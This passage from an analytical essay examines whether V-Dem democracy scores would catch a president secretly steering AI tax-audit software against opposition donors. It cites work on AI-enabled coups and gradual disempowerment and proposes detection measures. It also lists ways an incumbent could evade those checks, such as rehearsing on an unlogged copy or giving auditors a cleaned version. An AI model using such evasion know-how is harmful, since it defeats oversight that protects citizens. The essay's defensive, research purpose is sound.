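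The office then tells the software to treat traits such as large political donations, foreign grants and cash businesses in particular cities as signs of risk. Each choice is defensible, but together they describe the people who fund and organize the opposition. Many constitutions forbid officials to target people for their politics, but the instructions never mention a party, and no court has found a violation. The government obeys every ruling against it, holds elections on time and jails no journalists.

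Suppose ten million people file tax returns and the agency audits 1 percent of them. In a normal year it would audit about 200 of the opposition's 20,000 donors. Under the new instructions it audits 1,000. The extra 800 audits are less than 1 percent of the agency's 100,000, and each has a stated reason.

### What V-Dem's experts would see

The table gives the predicted responses of six V-Dem items, based on the wording of their questions. These predictions are untested because nobody has seen V-Dem score a case like this one. V-Dem publishes its scores only in March, so no change could appear until about fourteen months after the order.

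| V-Dem item | Would it move? | Event that would move it | Time until published scores change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial public administration | Probably, a little | A leak, or a newspaper's comparison of audit rates | 2 to 4 years |
| Predictable enforcement | Probably not, and it might rise | Firms showing that identical applications got different answers | 3 years or more, if ever |
| Executive oversight | Only if an auditor tests the system | The president's office refuses to show an auditor the instructions | 1 to 3 years |
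| Compliance with the courts | No | The government defies a ruling, which the scenario excludes | Never |
| Media self-censorship | Probably | Publishers face audits, and editors admit to dropping stories | 1 to 3 years |
| Election intimidation | Perhaps | Candidates and campaign workers report audits during the campaign | Just over 4 years |

Scores for predictable enforcement might rise because software applies the same criteria to every case, while human inspectors differ from office to office. A business owner who used to wait for a decision that depended on the inspector's mood would now get a quick answer with reasons. Most people would find the new system better, and experts could truthfully report an improvement.

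The executive oversight question in *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) has experts estimate how likely it is that a body such as an ombudsman or a prosecutor would investigate officials and issue an unfavorable decision if they were engaged in "unconstitutional, illegal, or unethical activity". The word "unethical" helps because it covers abuse that breaks no law. But the experts have to judge whether the auditor would act, and an honest auditor who can't see the software's instructions looks just as independent as before.

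The answer options on election intimidation fit the scenario badly. The top rating, 4, means the government did not harass the opposition at all. A 3 means sporadic violent harassment of one or two local branches. Nonviolent harassment first appears at 2, where it must be periodic and "possibly centrally coordinated". An expert who regards tax audits as harassment would therefore have to lower the rating by two steps, and a cautious expert would leave it at 4. The rating also covers the election period, so audits in the president's second year would hardly count. A separate question on whether the election was free and fair covers the whole pre-election period, but its lower ratings depend largely on whether irregularities could have changed the result.

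Several experts would also have to notice AI control of the administration for an indicator to change substantially. Nord and colleagues treat a change as substantial when it reaches 0.5 on the 0–4 scale and exceeds the margin of error. If five experts rate a country, one who lowers a rating by a full point moves the simple average by only 0.2, so about three of the five would have to do the same to reach 0.5.

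Even then the main indices would fall only slightly. Suppose that in the earlier example, a country with an LDI of 0.72, experts lower impartial administration from one of the best ratings in the data to average. Suppose also that more self-censorship, one of the nine items in the freedom of expression index, lowers that index from 0.88 to 0.84. The EDI then falls from 0.80 to 0.78 and the LDI from 0.72 to 0.69. The ERT rules require a fall of 0.10 in the EDI, five times as much. The fall in the LDI is about as large as the effect of experts' pessimism in Marquardt and colleagues' simulation, so nobody could confidently tell it from a change in the experts' mood.

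### Why the scores might hardly move

Experts rate what they can see or read about, and this scenario leaves little evidence. The president does not dismiss thousands of officials. Tax inspectors get a list of returns to check, with a reason beside each name, and most of the people on it have nothing to do with politics. Nobody has asked the inspectors to do anything wrong, so they don't resign in protest.

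The people who wrote the instructions could leak them. If there were five of them and each had a 5 percent chance of leaking in any given year, the chance of at least one leak over four years would be 64 percent. The president would still have about a one in three chance of reaching the election without a leak, and any leak might come late.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a deeper reason for doubt. It argues that governments are attentive to citizens partly because of explicit mechanisms, mainly voting, and partly because the state depends on people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce laws. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without it. It compares a state run largely by AI to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and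 tend to listen to them less. Elections and oversight boards could survive in an AI-run state while controlling less and less of what it does.

None of the five parts of the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) measures whether a government still needs the consent of its own staff, and neither does the Liberal Component Index (LCI). If that need is a more important check on power than the things the EDI does measure, the index misses the larger part of the problem.

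Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, made a similar argument in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She expects a country like the United States to keep holding elections, but imagines a small group using AI to shape who the candidates are and what voters hear, and making the decisions on foreign policy and investment itself. She expects little transparency by default, and people may struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a lasting shift in power. Courts and legislatures developed over centuries to check people who work at human speed.

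Both arguments are forecasts, with no data on any state that has gone this way, and both concern AI that can do most human work. Hadshar said she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI did not improve beyond its level at the time. Choosing audits, as in the scenario here, takes far less capable software. The scenario also differs from the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which politicians lose control too, because here the president is firmly in charge.

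A defender of the indices could say that a steady score would be correct. If voters can still vote the president out, the country is still an electoral democracy, and courts can deal with the injustice of 800 unfair audits.

That reply is right as long as the audits don't change who can compete. They would matter more if donors and organizers began to give up. If word of the audits led 15 percent of the opposition's donors to stop giving, the loss could decide a close election but not a lopsided one, and no expert could know which it would be until the votes were counted.

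### Why the abuse might come out anyway

People under audit talk to each other, and political donors are better connected than most. An opposition party could also check for targeting without government data by telephoning a random 500 of its donors. It would expect to find about 5 audits in a normal year and about 25 in the scenario, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The party would still have to rule out innocent explanations, since donors tend to be rich and tax agencies audit the rich more often. A fair comparison would use the governing party's donors with similar incomes.

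Complaints do not guarantee a quick end to the audits, though, as Robodebt showed. The audited donors would be far fewer than the people Robodebt billed, and many of the donors really would owe some tax.

Courts might find the pattern more easily than they would with human inspectors. To prove bias in a traditional agency, a plaintiff has to show what many officials were thinking. With AI, one set of written instructions governs every audit, and a judge could order the government to produce it. The plaintiff would still have to show that the president's office chose the risk traits in those instructions because of whom they would catch. Emails or earlier drafts might show that, if the office kept them.

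AI systems also leave traces when governments buy, test and connect them. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) reconstructed the histories of six systems from procurement notices, investigative reporting, outside evaluations and other public sources. The six include license plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck and a policing platform in China. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ between the two. These features include security agencies taking over administrative data, and human reviewers failing to carry out their reviews.

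This is encouraging for anyone hoping to detect the scenario, since outsiders worked out how even Chinese and Russian systems operate. But the researchers picked systems with enough public information to study, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many systems lack it. The finding also suggests that a country's democracy score is a poor guide to whether its AI systems are open to abuse.

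The American ratings are the best evidence that experts can react quickly. Nord and colleagues report that five of the six items in the table fell substantially between 2023 and 2025. The exception was election intimidation, which experts last rated for the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues connect the lower ratings for impartial administration with purges, mass departures and the dismantling of internal watchdogs. Experts apparently infer from who has left that the remaining officials will be less impartial, which would make V-Dem faster at detecting a takeover that starts with personnel.

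But those were conspicuous events, and one count lists more than 600 lawsuits against the Trump administration. The scenario has no such events or lawsuits. Scores would most likely stay flat or slip a little for a year or two, then fall after a leak or a court disclosure. Newspaper readers would learn of the abuse before the index reflected it. Later editions of V-Dem might then show the decline starting in the president's first year.

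### What to measure instead

V-Dem already has questions that suit the scenario better than the six in the table. Coppedge and colleagues list questions on whether access to public services, state jobs and state business opportunities depends on a person's political group, and one on whether political groups enjoy equal civil liberties. None of them counts toward the LDI. Forecasters could track them without collecting new data, but they too would register a change only if experts noticed it.

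Other measures would draw on records of what the government does. Each has a weak point that a determined incumbent could exploit.

| Measure | Sign of trouble | Who holds the data | How an incumbent could spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the software's instructions | The president's office can, without anyone's consent | Agencies' technical staff and suppliers | Record changes as maintenance, or have a supplier make them |
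| Enforcement rates by political affiliation | Opposition donors face far more audits than similar people | The tax agency has the audits, and election authorities have donor lists | Stop publishing donor lists, or add token audits of allies |
| Results of audits and appeals | Audits of opponents find less, or courts reverse more of them | The agency, courts and tribunals | Drop weak cases before a ruling, or slow down appeals |
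| Traces in review records | Officials resubmit one proposal in new wording until it passes | The agency that runs the review | Rehearse on a copy of the software that keeps no log |
| Registers of government AI | Systems go missing, or control of them moves | The government itself | Write vague entries, or claim a security exemption |
| Yearly reviews of each system's history | New links between databases, or safeguards that officials overrode | Procurement offices, suppliers and journalists | Use an existing contract, or classify the system |

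Control over the instructions is the only measure in the table certain to change on the day of the president's order. It is nearly a yes-or-no fact, so two researchers with the same documents should agree on it. A change doesn't prove abuse, because presidents may have good reasons to set priorities for the tax agency. The measure would be most useful for deciding when to start the slower checks.

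Enforcement rates test for abuse more directly, but the president's office could even them out, for example by ordering 800 extra audits of the governing party's own donors and closing them after a week. Researchers would therefore also need to compare how long audits last and how much money the agency demands. Collecting this information is risky, because an abusive government would want a file that links everyone's taxes to their politics. Sania and colleagues count both the misuse of administrative data and the coding of group traits among their enabling features. An independent statistics office could match the tax records with public donor lists, publish only the rates and then delete the file.

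Audit results can reveal that an agency needs less evidence to pursue opponents. Suppose audits normally find unpaid tax 60 percent of the time, and the agency audits 1,000 opposition donors instead of the usual 200. The 200 it would have audited anyway yield 120 cases of unpaid tax. If 25 percent of the extra 800, chosen on weaker evidence, also owe tax, that adds 200 cases. The overall rate for opposition donors would be 32 percent, roughly half the usual figure. Reversals on appeal are less revealing because a donor who really owes the money will lose the appeal whatever the reason for the audit, just as all 42 convictions in the earlier example were sound.

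Peterson suggests looking inside the review process. If political appointees are testing what will pass review, the records should show them reframing a rejected action several times, splitting it into smaller pieces or putting the steps in a strategic order. Honest officials revise rejected drafts too, so a single file would prove little. Researchers would need to check whether such revisions become more common after a change of government, especially in agencies where appointees can see the review's feedback and try again quickly. Peterson also predicts that later governments will undo only part of an inherited system, which researchers could check without seeing any confidential file.

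Public registers of algorithms would help with that check. Britain and the Netherlands publish descriptions of the algorithms their public bodies use, and Canada requires an impact assessment for automated decisions. A register can show that a system exists and what it is for, but it usually won't show recent changes to the traits the system treats as signs of risk. The government that might abuse a system also writes its entry.

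The method of Sania and colleagues depends less on the government's cooperation. They follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and rollout to its current state. They separate outside oversight, such as audits and lawsuits, from safeguards built into the system, such as logs and limits on keeping data, and note whether anyone overrode the safeguards. Researchers could repeat this every year and compare the results. In the scenario, the second review would show that tax, donation and grant records now feed the same software. But each system takes skilled people a long time to review, and the method works only as well as the country's press and procurement rules allow.

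In the strongest test, an auditor with a copy of the system and its instructions would delete every record of political donations and foreign grants, rerun last year's selection, and count how many opposition donors remain on the list. If the number fell from 1,000 to about 200, those records would explain the difference, and the agency would have to show evidence that they predict unpaid tax. An incumbent could cheat by handing over a copy with the bias removed, so the auditor would first need to confirm that the copy reproduces last year's actual audits. The auditor would also need the skill and computing power to run it. Hadshar's proposals to Qureshi include making sure that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists have leading AI systems, not only the executive.

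Interference with the data can itself be a warning. If a government stops publishing donor lists and audit rates after ten years, journalists will notice and experts will have an event to rate. If the data were never published, outsiders cannot tell whether a president is hiding something or just continuing earlier governments' practice. The indicators therefore work best if an earlier government, with no reason to fear the results, has already made publication routine.
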